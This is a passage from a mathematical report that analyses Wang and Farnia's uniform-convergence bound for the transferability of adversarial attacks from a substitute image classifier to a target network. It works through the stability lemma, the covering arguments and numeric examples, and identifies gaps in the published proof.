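(The theorem also requires a bounded loss, and the logistic loss is unbounded, but this makes no difference to the size of the attack.)

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues also suggests that the loss near real data curves less than the product bound allows. They trained a network with four weight layers and ELU activations on images of handwritten digits, with a penalty equivalent to λ ≈ 0.74. The attacker's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. If each of the four layers had norm 1, the product bound would require λ above 4. However, a check on training images doesn't guarantee the same result for other inputs, and Wang and Farnia's proof needs a condition that holds everywhere.

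### What the cap means for the attacks in use

Experimenters use much larger perturbations. Farnia and colleagues allowed a Euclidean length of 5% of the average input length, or about 2.44 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Wang and Farnia use the same 5% rule for their Euclidean attacks. The cap for three layers of norm 1 and τ = 0.5 is about one fifteenth of 2.44. Even with τ close to zero, a cap of 2.44 would require an S_w of at most 0.41. S_w includes the norm of the first matrix as one of its terms, so that matrix would have to shrink every input to less than half its length.

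Rescaling the images would not help, because the first matrix would have to change by the opposite factor to keep the network's outputs the same. The perturbation can instead be measured by its effect on the substitute's loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the inputs. The loss can rise by at most L_w times the length of the perturbation, and this product is at most (1 − τ)·L_w/S_w. Since L_w is the last term of S_w, the rise is never more than 1 − τ. For three layers and τ = 0.5, the loss can rise by at most 0.167 when the norms are 1 and 0.286 when they are 2.

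The network's output vector also moves by at most 1 − τ. If the substitute's score for the correct label exceeds every other score by more than √2, no attack that meets the theorem's condition can change its prediction. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their training method. Its guarantees hold when the penalty is large, but when the adversary has a large budget, it becomes a heuristic like competing methods.

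Wang and Farnia's theorem covers the penalised attack, but their experiments use one-step and PGD attacks within a norm ball, which are much stronger.

### How far the attack moves when the weights change

The finite set of representatives requires a limit on how much the attack changes between one substitute and its neighbour. Suppose that two substitutes satisfy the theorem's condition and differ only in one weight matrix, which is W_k in the first and W_k + Δ_k in the second. Call their attacks δ and δ̃. The lemma that Wang and Farnia published is

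‖δ(x, y) − δ̃(x, y)‖ ≤ [ L_w · S_w,k / (τ · λ · ‖W_k‖) ] · ‖Δ_k‖

where S_w,k contains only the terms of S_w that include W_k. For the first matrix it is the whole sum, and for the last matrix it is only L_w.

The proof starts from the two fixed-point equations. The difference between the attacks is 1/λ times the difference between two gradients, which belong to different networks and are taken at different perturbed inputs. Wang and Farnia change one of these at a time. They first keep the original network and move from x + δ to x + δ̃. By the margin condition, this contributes at most (1 − τ)·‖δ − δ̃‖. They then stay at x + δ̃ and replace the original network with the changed one. A separate lemma limits this contribution to

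q = L_w · S_w,k · ‖Δ_k‖ / (λ · ‖W_k‖)

Together the two steps give ‖δ − δ̃‖ ≤ (1 − τ)·‖δ − δ̃‖ + q. Subtracting (1 − τ)·‖δ − δ̃‖ from both sides leaves τ·‖δ − δ̃‖ ≤ q, and dividing by τ gives the bound ‖δ − δ̃‖ ≤ q/τ.

The factor 1/τ comes from feedback between the gradient and the perturbed input. Changing the weights changes the gradient, which moves the perturbed input by up to q. The gradient changes again at the new position, which moves the input by up to (1 − τ)·q more, then by up to (1 − τ)²·q, and so on. These movements total at most q/τ. Sinha and colleagues had proved a similar result for general smooth losses, with the strong-concavity constant of the attacker's problem in the denominator. Here that constant is at least τλ.

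For three layers of norm 1 and τ = 0.5, the smallest λ the condition permits is 6. With λ = 6, the lemma implies that a change of spectral norm 0.01 in the first matrix moves each perturbation by at most 0.01. The same change in the last matrix moves it by at most 0.0033, because the last matrix appears in only one of the three partial products.

A smaller margin allows somewhat larger perturbations but makes them much more sensitive to the weights. If τ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in this network and λ again takes its smallest permitted value, the cap on the perturbation's size rises from 0.167 to 0.3. For the same change in the first matrix, the limit on how far the perturbation can move rises ninefold. An attacker who wants the strongest attack the theorem covers would choose τ close to zero, where the lemma puts almost no limit on how far the attack can move when the weights change.

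The earlier version of the lemma, by Farnia and colleagues, lets all the matrices change at once and includes a term that grows with the length of the input. Changing an early matrix alters the signals that reach later activations, especially when the input is large. Wang and Farnia's lemma has no such term, which affects the size of their final bound.

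## The uniform-convergence bound and its proof

Because similar smooth substitutes produce similar attacks, the attacks from a finite set of networks can approximate all those that a class of substitutes can produce. Wang and Farnia use this to bound the transferability gap of every substitute in the class at once. Their proof adapts the one for ordinary classifiers in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017).

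### The theorem

The substitute h_w has weight matrices W₀, …, W_L, and the target f_v has V₀, …, V_K. No matrix has more than D rows or columns. The n sampled inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix X with ‖X‖₂ ≤ B. The number λ is fixed, and for some τ > 0 every substitute in the class satisfies

λ(1 − τ) ≥ L_w · S_w

This is the form that the proof uses, without the apparent misprint in the published statement.

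Under three further assumptions about the loss and the networks, the theorem gives the following bound. With probability at least 1 − ω over the draw of the sample, every substitute in the class satisfies

gap(δ_w) ≤ O( c·√(log(1/ω)/n) + (B + L_w/λ) · (R_V + L_w·R_w/τ²) · log(n)·log(D)/n )

The O(·) hides a constant factor that Wang and Farnia do not state.

The first term, the confidence term, has the same form as Hoeffding's bound for a single fixed function and does not depend on the networks. In this term, c is the largest absolute value of the loss and ω is the allowed probability that the bound fails.

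The second term is the price of letting the sample influence both networks. Its first factor, B + L_w/λ, is meant to limit the size of the perturbed data: B covers the clean inputs, and L_w/λ is the cap on the length of a perturbation. The second factor measures the capacity of the two networks, meaning roughly how many different functions they can produce. The target's part is

R_V = max over v of [ ξ₀‖V₀‖ · … · ξ_K‖V_K‖ · ( Σᵢ (‖Vᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Vᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2) ]

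where ξᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation before Vᵢ, and ξ₀ = 1. The product is a Lipschitz constant for the target. In the sum, ‖Vᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ adds up the Euclidean lengths of the rows of Vᵢ, one row for each unit in the layer. (This is the convention of Bartlett and colleagues. Wang and Farnia define the (2,1)-norm as the sum of the row lengths but then apply it to the transpose, which would literally give the columns.) Dividing by the spectral norm gives a ratio that shows how widely a layer spreads its weights. The ratio is 1 if only one unit has non-zero weights, and 100 for the 100 × 100 identity matrix.

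The substitute's capacity has the same second factor, but the sum of partial products S_w replaces the single product:

R_w = S_w · ( Σᵢ (‖Wᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The theorem multiplies R_w by L_w/τ². The factor 1/τ² is 4 for τ = 0.5 and 100 for τ = 0.1, so a substitute close to the limit of the smoothness condition has a much weaker guarantee.

The attacker can calculate L_w and R_w from the weights of the particular substitute. R_V is the largest value in the whole target class, so it depends on what the attacker assumes about a network they cannot see.

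### What each assumption does

Under Assumption 1, the loss is bounded by c and is 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth as a function of the network's output. The proof needs the bound only for the target's loss, so that no single example can move the sample average by much. It needs smoothness only for the substitute's loss, where limiting how fast the gradient can change makes the attack unique and stable. It uses the Lipschitz property for both losses, to cap the length of the attack and to ensure that two targets with similar outputs have similar losses.

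The usual cross-entropy loss violates the assumption because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches 0. Cutting it off at a fixed value makes it bounded but creates a kink at the cut-off, so it is no longer smooth. Its Lipschitz constant is also √2 instead of 1, though dividing the loss by √2 fixes this. A loss equal to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label meets all three conditions, with c = 1. The attacker could also use two losses, because the proof never requires boundedness and smoothness for the same network. They could compute perturbations with the ordinary cross-entropy and score them with the cut-off version, after rescaling both.

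Assumption 2 requires each activation φᵢ in the substitute to be γᵢ-Lipschitz and γᵢ-smooth, with φᵢ(0) = 0. The hyperbolic tangent and ELU qualify with γᵢ = 1, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, qualifies with γᵢ of about 1.13. The logistic sigmoid fails because its value at 0 is 0.5. ReLU fails because its kink at 0 lets the network's gradient jump, so no finite λ is large enough. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, has the same problem. ELU and ReLU networks generalised about equally well in the adversarial training experiments of Farnia and colleagues, which suggests that the restriction may matter little in practice, but the proof still doesn't cover ReLU.

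Assumption 3 places a weaker condition on the target, whose activations ψᵢ must be ξᵢ-Lipschitz with ψᵢ(0) = 0. The activations may have kinks, as ReLU does, because the proof never differentiates the target. The proof uses the Lipschitz constants to track how an error in one layer grows in later ones, and the condition ψᵢ(0) = 0 to ensure that layer i multiplies the norm of its input by at most ξᵢ‖Vᵢ‖. Neither assumption allows for bias terms, the constants that most networks add after multiplying by a weight matrix.

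The covering argument uses the limit B on the data because the number of representatives required grows with the norm of the inputs. Images satisfy this limit automatically because pixel values have a fixed range.

The condition on λ ensures that the attack is unique, has limited length and is stable when the weights change. λ must also be fixed before the attacker sees the sample. An attacker who tries ten values and keeps the one that works best on the sample can still apply the theorem to each value with failure probability ω/10, provided the substitutes satisfy the condition for each value.

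### Covering a network's outputs

The result that Wang and Farnia extend concerns a single classifier on unperturbed data. Its margin on an example is the score it gives the correct label minus the highest score it gives any other label. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − ω, every network F and every threshold θ > 0 satisfy

error rate on new data ≤ share of the sample with margin at most θ + Õ( ‖X‖₂·R_F·log(D)/(θn) + √(log(1/ω)/n) )

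R_F has the same form as R_V but for one network, and Õ hides logarithmic factors as well as constants. (The original is slightly more general. It measures each weight matrix by its distance from a reference matrix, which can be the identity for residual networks. Wang and Farnia set the reference to zero.)

The bound divides the network's norms by θ because margins depend on the scale of the weights, a point that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also stresses. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any predicted label, so large margins alone are not evidence that a network generalises well. It also makes R_F ten times larger, so the ratio R_F/θ stays the same.

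The proof uses covering numbers. It combines a function's outputs on the n sampled inputs into one list of numbers, and measures the distance between two functions by the Euclidean distance between their lists. The covering number N(r) is the smallest number of functions in the class such that every function in the class lies within distance r of one of them. A smaller r requires more functions.

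Bartlett and colleagues begin with a single layer. Their matrix-covering lemma covers the products XA, where X contains the data entering the layer and A its weights. If ‖X‖₂ ≤ b and ‖A‖₂,₁ ≤ a, and A has d rows and m columns, then

log N(r) ≤ ⌈a²b²/r²⌉ · log(2dm)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here the data form the rows of X and the product has the weights on the right, so A is the transpose of the layer's usual weight matrix.

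The proof builds XA from simple blocks. Each block is a matrix with m columns, all zero except one, which is a column of X rescaled to length 1 and given a plus or minus sign. There are 2dm such blocks, and XA is a·b times a weighted average of them. If we draw k blocks at random, with probabilities equal to these weights, the expected squared distance between XA and a·b times their plain average is at most a²b²/k, so at least one choice of k blocks comes that close. Setting k = ⌈a²b²/r²⌉ makes the distance at most r, and there are at most (2dm)^k ways to choose the blocks. This argument is known as Maurey's sparsification lemma.

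For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs and a·b/r = 10, the lemma gives log N(r) ≤ 100 · log(20,000), or about 990. A grid with only two values for each of the 10,000 weights would have 2^10,000 points, and the logarithm of that number is about 6,931. The lemma gives a smaller number because it covers the layer's outputs on the sample, XA, rather than the weights. If a pixel is black, with value 0, in every sampled image, the weights on that pixel don't affect XA, so the cover doesn't need separate points for their different values.

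The norm of X in this lemma is the entrywise one, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

‖X‖₂ = √( ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖² )

Wang and Farnia write that ‖·‖₂ means the spectral norm when applied to a matrix. The covering lemma requires the entrywise norm, so B must bound the entrywise norm of the input matrix X. For 1,000 inputs of length 1, this norm equals 31.6, and in general it grows like √n. If those 1,000 inputs are orthogonal, the spectral norm of X is only 1.

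To cover a whole network, Bartlett and colleagues first cover the outputs of the first layer. They then pass each representative through the activation and cover the second layer's outputs for that particular input. They repeat this step up to the last layer. The numbers of representatives multiply, so their logarithms add. An error made in one layer is multiplied by at most the product of the later layers' Lipschitz constants. For example, in a two-layer ReLU network whose second matrix has spectral norm 2, an error of r₁ in the first layer and r₂ in the second gives a final error of at most 2r₁ + r₂.

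The remaining choice is how to divide the total permitted error r among the layers. The cost of giving layer i an error share eᵢ, measured at the output, is proportional to qᵢ²/eᵢ², where qᵢ is the ratio of the layer's (2,1)-norm to its spectral norm. Minimising the total cost with Σeᵢ = r makes eᵢ proportional to qᵢ^(2/3), and the minimum is (Σqᵢ^(2/3))³/r². This is where the unusual exponents in R_V and R_w come from. For a network with spectral norm limits sᵢ and Lipschitz constants ρᵢ, the result is

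log N(r) ≤ (‖X‖₂²·log(2D²)/r²) · Πᵢ ρᵢ²sᵢ² · ( Σᵢ qᵢ^(2/3) )³

### Covering every pair of substitute and target

The losses in the transferability gap, ℓ(f_v(x + δ_w(x, y)), y), depend on two sets of weights, v for the target and w for the substitute. Wang and Farnia start with upper bounds on the spectral norm and the (2,1)-norm of every weight matrix in both networks. They then split the permitted error r equally between the target and the substitute.

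The layer-by-layer argument works almost unchanged for the target. Once the attack is fixed, the perturbed inputs x + δ_w(x, y) are the data that enter the target's first layer. The proof replaces the factor ‖X‖₂ with B + L_w/λ, its bound on the perturbed data. Since the loss is 1-Lipschitz, a cover of the target's outputs is also a cover of its losses.

The substitute never processes the data that the target sees. Its weights affect the target's loss only through the attack, so Wang and Farnia carry a cover of the weights over to a cover of the attacks. Suppose that a representative differs from the substitute in matrix W_k by a matrix of spectral norm r′_k. Their stability lemma limits how far each perturbation then moves, and the target can magnify this movement by its own Lipschitz constant, L_v. The change in the loss from all the substitute's matrices together is therefore at most

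Σ_k [ L_v · L_w · S_w,k / (τλ‖W_k‖) ] · r′_k

In the example with three layers of norm 1, τ = 0.5 and λ = 6, an error of 0.01 in the first matrix moved each perturbation by at most 0.01. For a target with L_v = 2, the loss would then change by at most 0.02. Wang and Farnia choose the radii r′_k so that the sum equals r/2, again dividing the error among the layers by the 2/3 rule. A smaller τ makes every r′_k smaller, which requires a finer cover of the weights.

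Combining the covers works like adding layers to a network. For each representative attack there is a separate cover of the target, because each attack gives the target different inputs. The total number of pairs is at most the number of representative attacks times the largest number of representative targets for any one attack. The logarithms add up, and the proof arrives at

log N(r) ≤ C/r², with √C ≤ 2·√log(2D²) · [ L_w·R_w/λ + (B + L_w/λ)·R_V ]

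The proof counts the representative attacks by applying the matrix-covering formula with the perturbations in place of the layer's input. That formula comes from a lemma that covers products of data and weights, but the stability lemma requires a cover of the weights in spectral norm. The substitute's term also changes from L_w·R_w/λ in this formula to (B + L_w/λ)·L_w·R_w/τ² in the theorem.

Farnia and colleagues had proved a related bound for the same penalised attack, under the same kind of condition on λ but with a different technique. In their setting, a single network both generates the perturbations and is the classifier under attack. The double cover allows Wang and Farnia to separate these two roles.

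### From covers to random signs

A covering number describes how large a class is, but the theorem needs to know how far sample averages can stray from expectations. Rademacher complexity links the two. Toss a fair coin for each example to get signs s₁, …, sₙ, each +1 or −1, and let the class pick the function g whose losses match the signs best. The Rademacher complexity on the sample is the average result over all coin tosses:

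Rad = (1/n) · E[ max over g of Σᵢ sᵢ·g(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

A class with one function scores 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample scores 1/2, because it can put a 1 wherever the sign is plus, which on average is half the examples. Such a class can fit noise, so its low sample loss gives no information about new data.

If a finite class produces N lists of losses, each with Euclidean length at most M, its Rademacher complexity is at most M·√(2·log N)/n. One could pick a single radius r, apply this bound to the representatives, and add r/√n to account for the distance between each function and its representative. With log N(r) = C/r² and losses between 0 and 1, the best choice of r gives a bound of 2·(2C)^(1/4)/√n. When the inputs have a typical length that doesn't depend on n, B² and hence C grow in proportion to n, so the bound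 shrinks only like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

Dudley's integral improves on this by using covers of many radii at once: √n, √n/2, √n/4 and so on. It reaches each function through a chain of steps, from a coarse representative to a finer one and then to a still finer one. There are few coarse steps, though each is long, while the fine steps are numerous but short. Adding up the finite-class limit for all the steps gives, for losses between 0 and 1,

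Rad ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) · ∫ √(log N(r)) dr, with r running from α to √n

for any α > 0. The first term accounts for the distance that remains when the chain stops at radius α.

In the present case the square root of log N(r) is at most √C/r, and the integral of 1/r is a logarithm. Wang and Farnia, like Bartlett and colleagues, take α = 1/n. The integral is then at most √C · log(n^(3/2)), and the result is

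Rad ≤ 4/n^(3/2) + 18·log(n)·√C/n

This explains the factor log(n)/n in the theorem. That factor is multiplied by √C, which contains B, and B grows like √n for typical data. The target's part of the bound therefore shrinks like log(n)/√n, which is no faster than the 1/√n of the confidence term but clearly faster than n^(−1/4).

### From random signs to the gap

The next step is a standard theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ω, every function g in the class satisfies

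average of g on the sample − expected value of g ≤ 2·Rad + 3·√( log(2/ω)/(2n) )

The term 2·Rad comes from comparing the sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution. Swapping an example with its counterpart reverses the sign of the difference between their losses, but both orders are equally likely. Attaching random signs to the differences therefore doesn't change their average behaviour, and each of the two samples then contributes one Rademacher complexity. The last term accounts for the randomness of the sample. Replacing one example changes the average loss by at most 1/n, so the largest difference over the class stays close to its mean. For n = 1,000 and ω = 0.05, this term is 0.129, compared with 0.043 in Hoeffding's bound for a fixed function. If the loss has a range of c instead of 1, the last term is multiplied by c.

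The argument so far fixes the norm limits in advance, whereas the theorem refers to the norms of each individual substitute. Bartlett and colleagues close the same gap in their own proof with a union bound. They apply the result to an infinite sequence of increasing norm limits and allow the k-th limit a failure probability of ω/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to ω, so the total probability of failure is at most ω. The bound for each network then uses the smallest limits that fit it, which adds a few logarithmic terms and makes the norms in the bound slightly larger. The published proof by Wang and Farnia goes from fixed limits to individual values of L_w and R_w without this step, but the same union bound should justify it.

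The result now holds simultaneously for all pairs of substitute and target. For any one substitute, it therefore bounds the largest difference, over all targets, between sample loss and expected loss. By the min-difference inequality, the same bound applies to the transferability gap.

### The case for small spectral norms

Wang and Farnia read the theorem as a reason to train the substitute with spectral regularisation, which keeps the spectral norms of its weight matrices small. One common method, spectral normalisation, rescales any matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit β.

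The effect on the bound can be large because the norms multiply across layers. The substitute's capacity term contains the product L_w·S_w, which for three layers with 1-Lipschitz activations is 3 if every norm is 1, 11.4 if every norm is 1.3, and 112 if every norm is 2. Rescaling a matrix does not change the ratio of its (2,1)-norm to its spectral norm, so the other factor in R_w stays the same. Smaller norms also make the smoothness condition easier to meet, so the attacker can use a smaller λ or keep a larger margin τ.

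Some independent evidence supports treating these norms as a measure of capacity. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. The product of the spectral norms closely tracked the difference between test error and training error, but the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. They also proved that, for single-output ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most p, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times ‖X‖₂·p/n. (Their paper omits the division by n, which their own definition of the complexity requires.) Therefore, no analysis of that class through Rademacher complexity can avoid the product entirely.

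Regularisation has had mixed results in these two lines of work. Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, made no visible difference to the margins that Bartlett and colleagues measured. Farnia and colleagues had more success with spectral normalisation, which raised the test accuracy of adversarially trained AlexNets on perturbed CIFAR-10 images by 9 percentage points for the one-step attack, 11 for PGD and 4 for the penalised attack. However, their experiment measured how well a classifier resists attacks, not how well attacks computed on it transfer.

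The theorem does not directly show that regularising the substitute improves attacks. Regularisation does not change R_V, so it has little effect on the bound if the target's capacity dominates. More importantly, a substitute whose weights are all zero has the smallest possible norms, L_w = R_w = 0, but its attack is the zero perturbation. Shrinking the norms improves the attacker's guarantee, L̂(δ_w) minus the bound, only if the bound falls by more than the empirical score L̂(δ_w). The theorem does not describe how the score changes, so experiments are needed to test whether regularised substitutes produce more transferable attacks.

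## How large the bound is and whether its accounting holds

The complexity term in Wang and Farnia's theorem has the sample size n in its denominator, but it shrinks much more slowly than 1/n because the data norm B in the numerator grows like √n.

### The rate is 1/√n

If each input has length at most b, B can be as large as b√n, and dividing by n leaves b/√n. A sample ten times larger therefore shrinks the term by a factor of about 3.2, or somewhat less with the log(n) factor included.

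The rate is the same if B is a spectral norm, as the published notation suggests. The spectral norm of a matrix with d columns is at least its entrywise norm divided by √d, and the number of pixels d stays fixed as the sample grows. A faster rate would also contradict Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks. That bound is proportional to ‖X‖₂/n, which is b/√n when every input has length b.

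The perturbations need the same correction. They form a second matrix with one row per input, and each row can have length L_w/λ, so the entrywise norm can reach √n·L_w/λ. The published proof uses L_w/λ for the whole matrix. The spectral norm does not justify this either: if a substitute moves every input by the same amount in the same direction, the spectral and entrywise norms of the perturbation matrix are equal. With both corrections, the complexity term becomes

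(b + L_w/λ) · (R_V + L_w·R_w/τ²) · log(n)·log(D)/√n

The second correction makes little difference to the target's part of the bound, because the smoothness condition keeps L_w/λ below 1/S_w, which is usually tiny compared with the length of an image. Farnia and colleagues had stated their earlier bound for the penalised attack in this form, with a limit on each input and a rate of 1/√n.

### The stability lemma leaves out the length of the input

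The following checks are this report's own calculations, based on the proof in Wang and Farnia's supplement. They concern the substitute's part of the bound, which depends on how much an attack's perturbation changes when the substitute's weights change.

To test the published stability lemma, which contains no input length, take a substitute with one input and two weights,

h(x) = W₁ · sin(W₀·x), with W₀ = W₁ = 1

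The sine is 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth and equals 0 at 0, so it satisfies the assumption on activations. Let the loss equal the network's output when that output is between −1 and 1, and level off smoothly outside that range so that it stays bounded. Within that range, the slope of the loss at x is W₁W₀·cos(W₀x).

At x = 30 the slope is 0.154. Raising W₀ to 1.01 changes it to 0.444, a difference of 0.289. In this network L_w and both partial products are 1, so the lemma limits the change in slope to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The lemma fails because the change in W₀ is multiplied by the input, which moves the sine's argument from 30 to 30.3.

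The error also affects the attack. With λ = 5 and τ = 0.5, both networks satisfy the smoothness condition. The λ-optimal perturbation at x = 30 is 0.038 for the first network and 0.108 for the second. The difference of 0.070 is nearly nine times the lemma's limit of 0.008.

The lemma also omits the weights' direct effect on the gradient. The gradient is a product that contains every weight matrix, so changing a matrix changes the gradient even if no activation slope changes. For the one-layer network h(x) = 0.5·x, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the gradient by 0.01 at every input, but the lemma bounds the change at 0.005.

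Both omissions are easy to repair. Suppose that only W_k changes, by Δ_k, and compare the loss gradients of the two networks at a point z. Replacing W_k in the product changes the gradient by at most L_w·‖Δ_k‖/‖W_k‖. The signal leaving layer i, for every i from k onwards, also moves by at most ‖z‖ times the partial product up to layer i, times ‖Δ_k‖/‖W_k‖. This changes the activation slopes and the slope of the loss. Adding up the effects gives

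change in the loss gradient ≤ L_w · (1 + ‖z‖·S_w,k) · ‖Δ_k‖/‖W_k‖

The rest of the published argument then works as before, and dividing by τλ gives the limit for the attack. Farnia and colleagues' earlier lemma already includes both effects.

The correction is large for images. In the example with three layers of norm 1, τ = 0.5 and λ = 6, the published lemma implied that a change of 0.01 in the first matrix moves each perturbation by at most 0.01. For inputs of length 30, the corrected limit is 0.31. The perturbations have length at most 0.167, so any two are at most 0.333 apart even without the lemma. The corrected limit is only slightly tighter than this for a weight change of 0.01, so a useful cover needs much finer steps.

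### A cover of products is not a cover of weights

The stability lemma needs a cover of the weights in spectral norm, but Wang and Farnia take the size of this cover from a lemma by Bartlett and colleagues that covers products XA, where A is a weight matrix and X is here the matrix of perturbations. The substitute never multiplies the perturbations by its weights. Two different weight matrices can also give the same XA, so a cover of the products need not be a cover of the weights.

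The lemma does cover the weights themselves if X is the identity matrix. The entrywise norm of the D × D identity is √D, so for weights with a (2,1)-norm of at most a, the count becomes

log N(r) ≤ ⌈a²D/r²⌉ · log(2D²)

The extra factor D is more than a weakness of this particular lemma. With 500 inputs, the matrices in which only one given unit has non-zero weights, with total length at most a, form a ball of radius a in 500 dimensions. Comparing volumes shows that covering this ball takes at least 2⁵⁰⁰ balls of radius a/2, and the logarithm of that number is 347. For a data matrix of norm 1, the covering lemma would give a logarithm of only 52, which is too small. For the identity matrix it gives about 26,000, which is valid but loose.

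A proof might avoid the dimension factor if, unlike the published one, it followed the signals forwards and the gradients backwards through the substitute. It would then have to cover only what the weights do to the sampled inputs.

### Factors that disappear from the final constant

Let L_V be the largest Lipschitz constant in the target class. Wang and Farnia correctly include L_V and 1/τ when they choose how finely to cover the substitute's weights. Both factors should then appear in the number of representatives, but the proof's final constant C omits them, along with a factor L_w/λ. In the theorem, 1/τ² reappears without explanation, but L_V is still missing.

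The omission of L_V matters. If the class allows every target's last matrix to be ten times larger, the same movement of the attack can change a target's loss ten times as much, but the substitute's part of the theorem stays the same.

The proof also mixes two ways of measuring distance. The stability lemma limits the change in each loss, but the cover uses the Euclidean distance between lists of n losses. If each of 50,000 losses changes by 0.001, the lists before and after the change are about 0.22 apart. The cover of the substitute's weights must therefore be finer by a factor of √n.

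The next table compares the versions of the substitute's part of √C, omitting numerical constants and logarithms. The final bound contains √C divided by n. In the table, R_w = S_w·Q_w, where Q_w measures how spread out the layers' weights are, and b̄ = b + L_w/λ is the maximum length of a perturbed input.

| Version | Substitute's part |
|---|---|
| Implied by the radii chosen in the proof | (L_w/λ) · L_V·L_w·R_w/(τλ) |
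| Printed at the end of the covering argument | L_w·R_w/λ |
| Printed in the theorem | (B + L_w/λ) · L_w·R_w/τ² |
| With all the corrections | √(nD) · L_V·L_w·(1 + b̄·S_w)·Q_w/(τλ) |

Because of these gaps, the published argument does not establish the substitute's part of the theorem, though they do not prove the theorem false. The target's part holds once the data norm includes its factor of √n. The apparent misprint in the theorem's smoothness condition does not affect the result if every layer's norm is at least 1.

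The corrected version also weakens the case for spectral regularisation. The smoothness condition requires λ to grow with L_w·S_w, and λ is in the denominator, so the spectral norms almost cancel if the attacker always uses the smallest permitted λ. With τ = 0.5 and inputs of length 30, the factor L_w·(1 + b̄·S_w)/(τλ) is 30.5 for three layers of norm 1 and 30.1 for three layers of norm 2, although L_w·S_w rises from 3 to 112.

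Smaller norms do reduce the corrected term if λ stays fixed, but they also shrink the perturbations. At λ = 224, the smallest value permitted for layers of norm 2, reducing the layer norms from 2 to 1 lowers the factor from 30.1 to 0.8. It also lowers the cap on the perturbation from 0.036 to 0.0045, so the attacker gets a better guarantee for an attack that hardly changes the input.

### Counting the substitute's weights instead

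A simpler argument needs neither the matrix-covering lemma nor the target's capacity R_V. It uses the fact that, for each attack, an upper bound on the gap has to control only the target with the lowest expected loss. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, the substitute has p weights, and its whole weight vector has Euclidean length at most M. Let K be the most that any target's loss on a perturbed input can change per unit of distance the substitute's weights move. Multiplying the bound in the corrected stability lemma by L_V gives such a K. A general lemma proved by Sinha and colleagues does the same for other smooth models.

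1. Before seeing the sample, pick substitutes from the class that are more than r apart, until no further one fits. Every substitute in the class is then within r of a chosen one. By comparing volumes, there are at most (1 + 2M/r)^p of them.
2. For each chosen substitute, take the target v° with the lowest expected loss against its attack. This target depends on the distribution but not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The chance that its sample loss exceeds its expected loss by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).
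3. Apply the union bound to all the chosen substitutes. The difference between the sample loss and the expected loss of v° is an upper limit on the gap, so this bounds the gap of every chosen substitute at once.
4. Any other substitute has a chosen one within distance r. Exchanging their attacks changes the loss of every target by at most K·r. The two scores therefore change by at most K·r each, and the gap by at most 2K·r.

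Setting r = 1/(K·n) gives, with probability at least 1 − ω, for every substitute in the class:

gap(δ_w) ≤ √( (p·log(3MKn) + log(1/ω)) / (2n) ) + 2/n

If the loss lies between −c and c, the square root needs a factor of 2c, so the bound is of order c·√((p·log(n·constants) + log(1/ω))/n).

The target class may contain networks of any size, with ReLU activations and bias terms, as long as one Lipschitz constant holds for all of them. The substitute must still satisfy the smoothness condition, because otherwise its attack might be unstable or not unique. The argument limits only how much weaker the attack is on new data than on the sample. Bounding how much stronger it is would require control over the target that fits the perturbed sample best, so the size of the target class would matter again.

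The weight norms appear only in M and K, which are inside the logarithm. For a substitute with three orthogonal 500 × 500 layers, p is 750,000 and M is 38.7. With inputs of length 30, λ = 6, τ = 0.5 and L_V = 1, K is about 38, and the bound for n = 50,000 is 12.0. Doubling every spectral norm in both the substitute and the target, and raising λ to the new minimum of 224, increases the bound only to 12.7. An attacker who relied on this bound would have little reason to regularise the spectral norms and a strong reason to use fewer weights.

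Bartlett and colleagues point out that an earlier covering proof for neural networks, which covered the parameters explicitly, had the number of parameters as a factor. They designed their own proof to replace that factor with norms. Whether this gives a smaller bound depends on how large the norms are compared with the number of parameters.

### What the published term comes to

A bound is vacuous if it exceeds the largest value the bounded quantity can take. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap cannot be more than 1, so any bound above 1 is vacuous.

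Take a target class whose largest capacity belongs to a network with three orthogonal 500 × 500 layers and 1-Lipschitz activations. An orthogonal matrix keeps the length of every vector, so each spectral norm is 1. Each matrix has 500 rows of length 1, which makes the ratio of its (2,1)-norm to its spectral norm 500. The capacity is

R_V = 1 · (3 · 500^(2/3))^(3/2) ≈ 2,600

Let the inputs have length b = 30 and let n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The length of 30 is a modest choice. The average CIFAR-10 image in the experiments of Farnia and colleagues has a length of about 49. With log(n) = 10.8, log(D) = 6.2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the target's term is

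30 · 2,600 · 10.8 · 6.2 / √50,000 ≈ 23,000

Misreading B as the length of a single input, and so using B = 30 with n in the denominator, gives a bound of 105. Both this value and the correct one are vacuous, but the misreading understates the bound by a factor of more than 200.

Setting the constant to 1 understates the bound that the published proof gives. The steps of that proof give the target's part a factor of 72·√log(2D²) instead of log(D), which brings the term close to a million. Bartlett and colleagues have the same 72 in the explicit version of their own bound.

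An orthogonal matrix has the largest possible ratio for its size, because no row can be longer than the spectral norm. At the other extreme, a class of networks with one active unit per layer would have R_V = 5.2 at the same spectral norms, and the term would still be 47.

| Calculation for n = 50,000 and b = 30 | Value |
|---|---|
| Target's term, orthogonal layers, rate 1/√n | 23,000 |
| The same term with B misread as 30 | 105 |
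| Target's term with the smallest possible ratios | 47 |
| Whole bound from counting 750,000 substitute weights | 12 |

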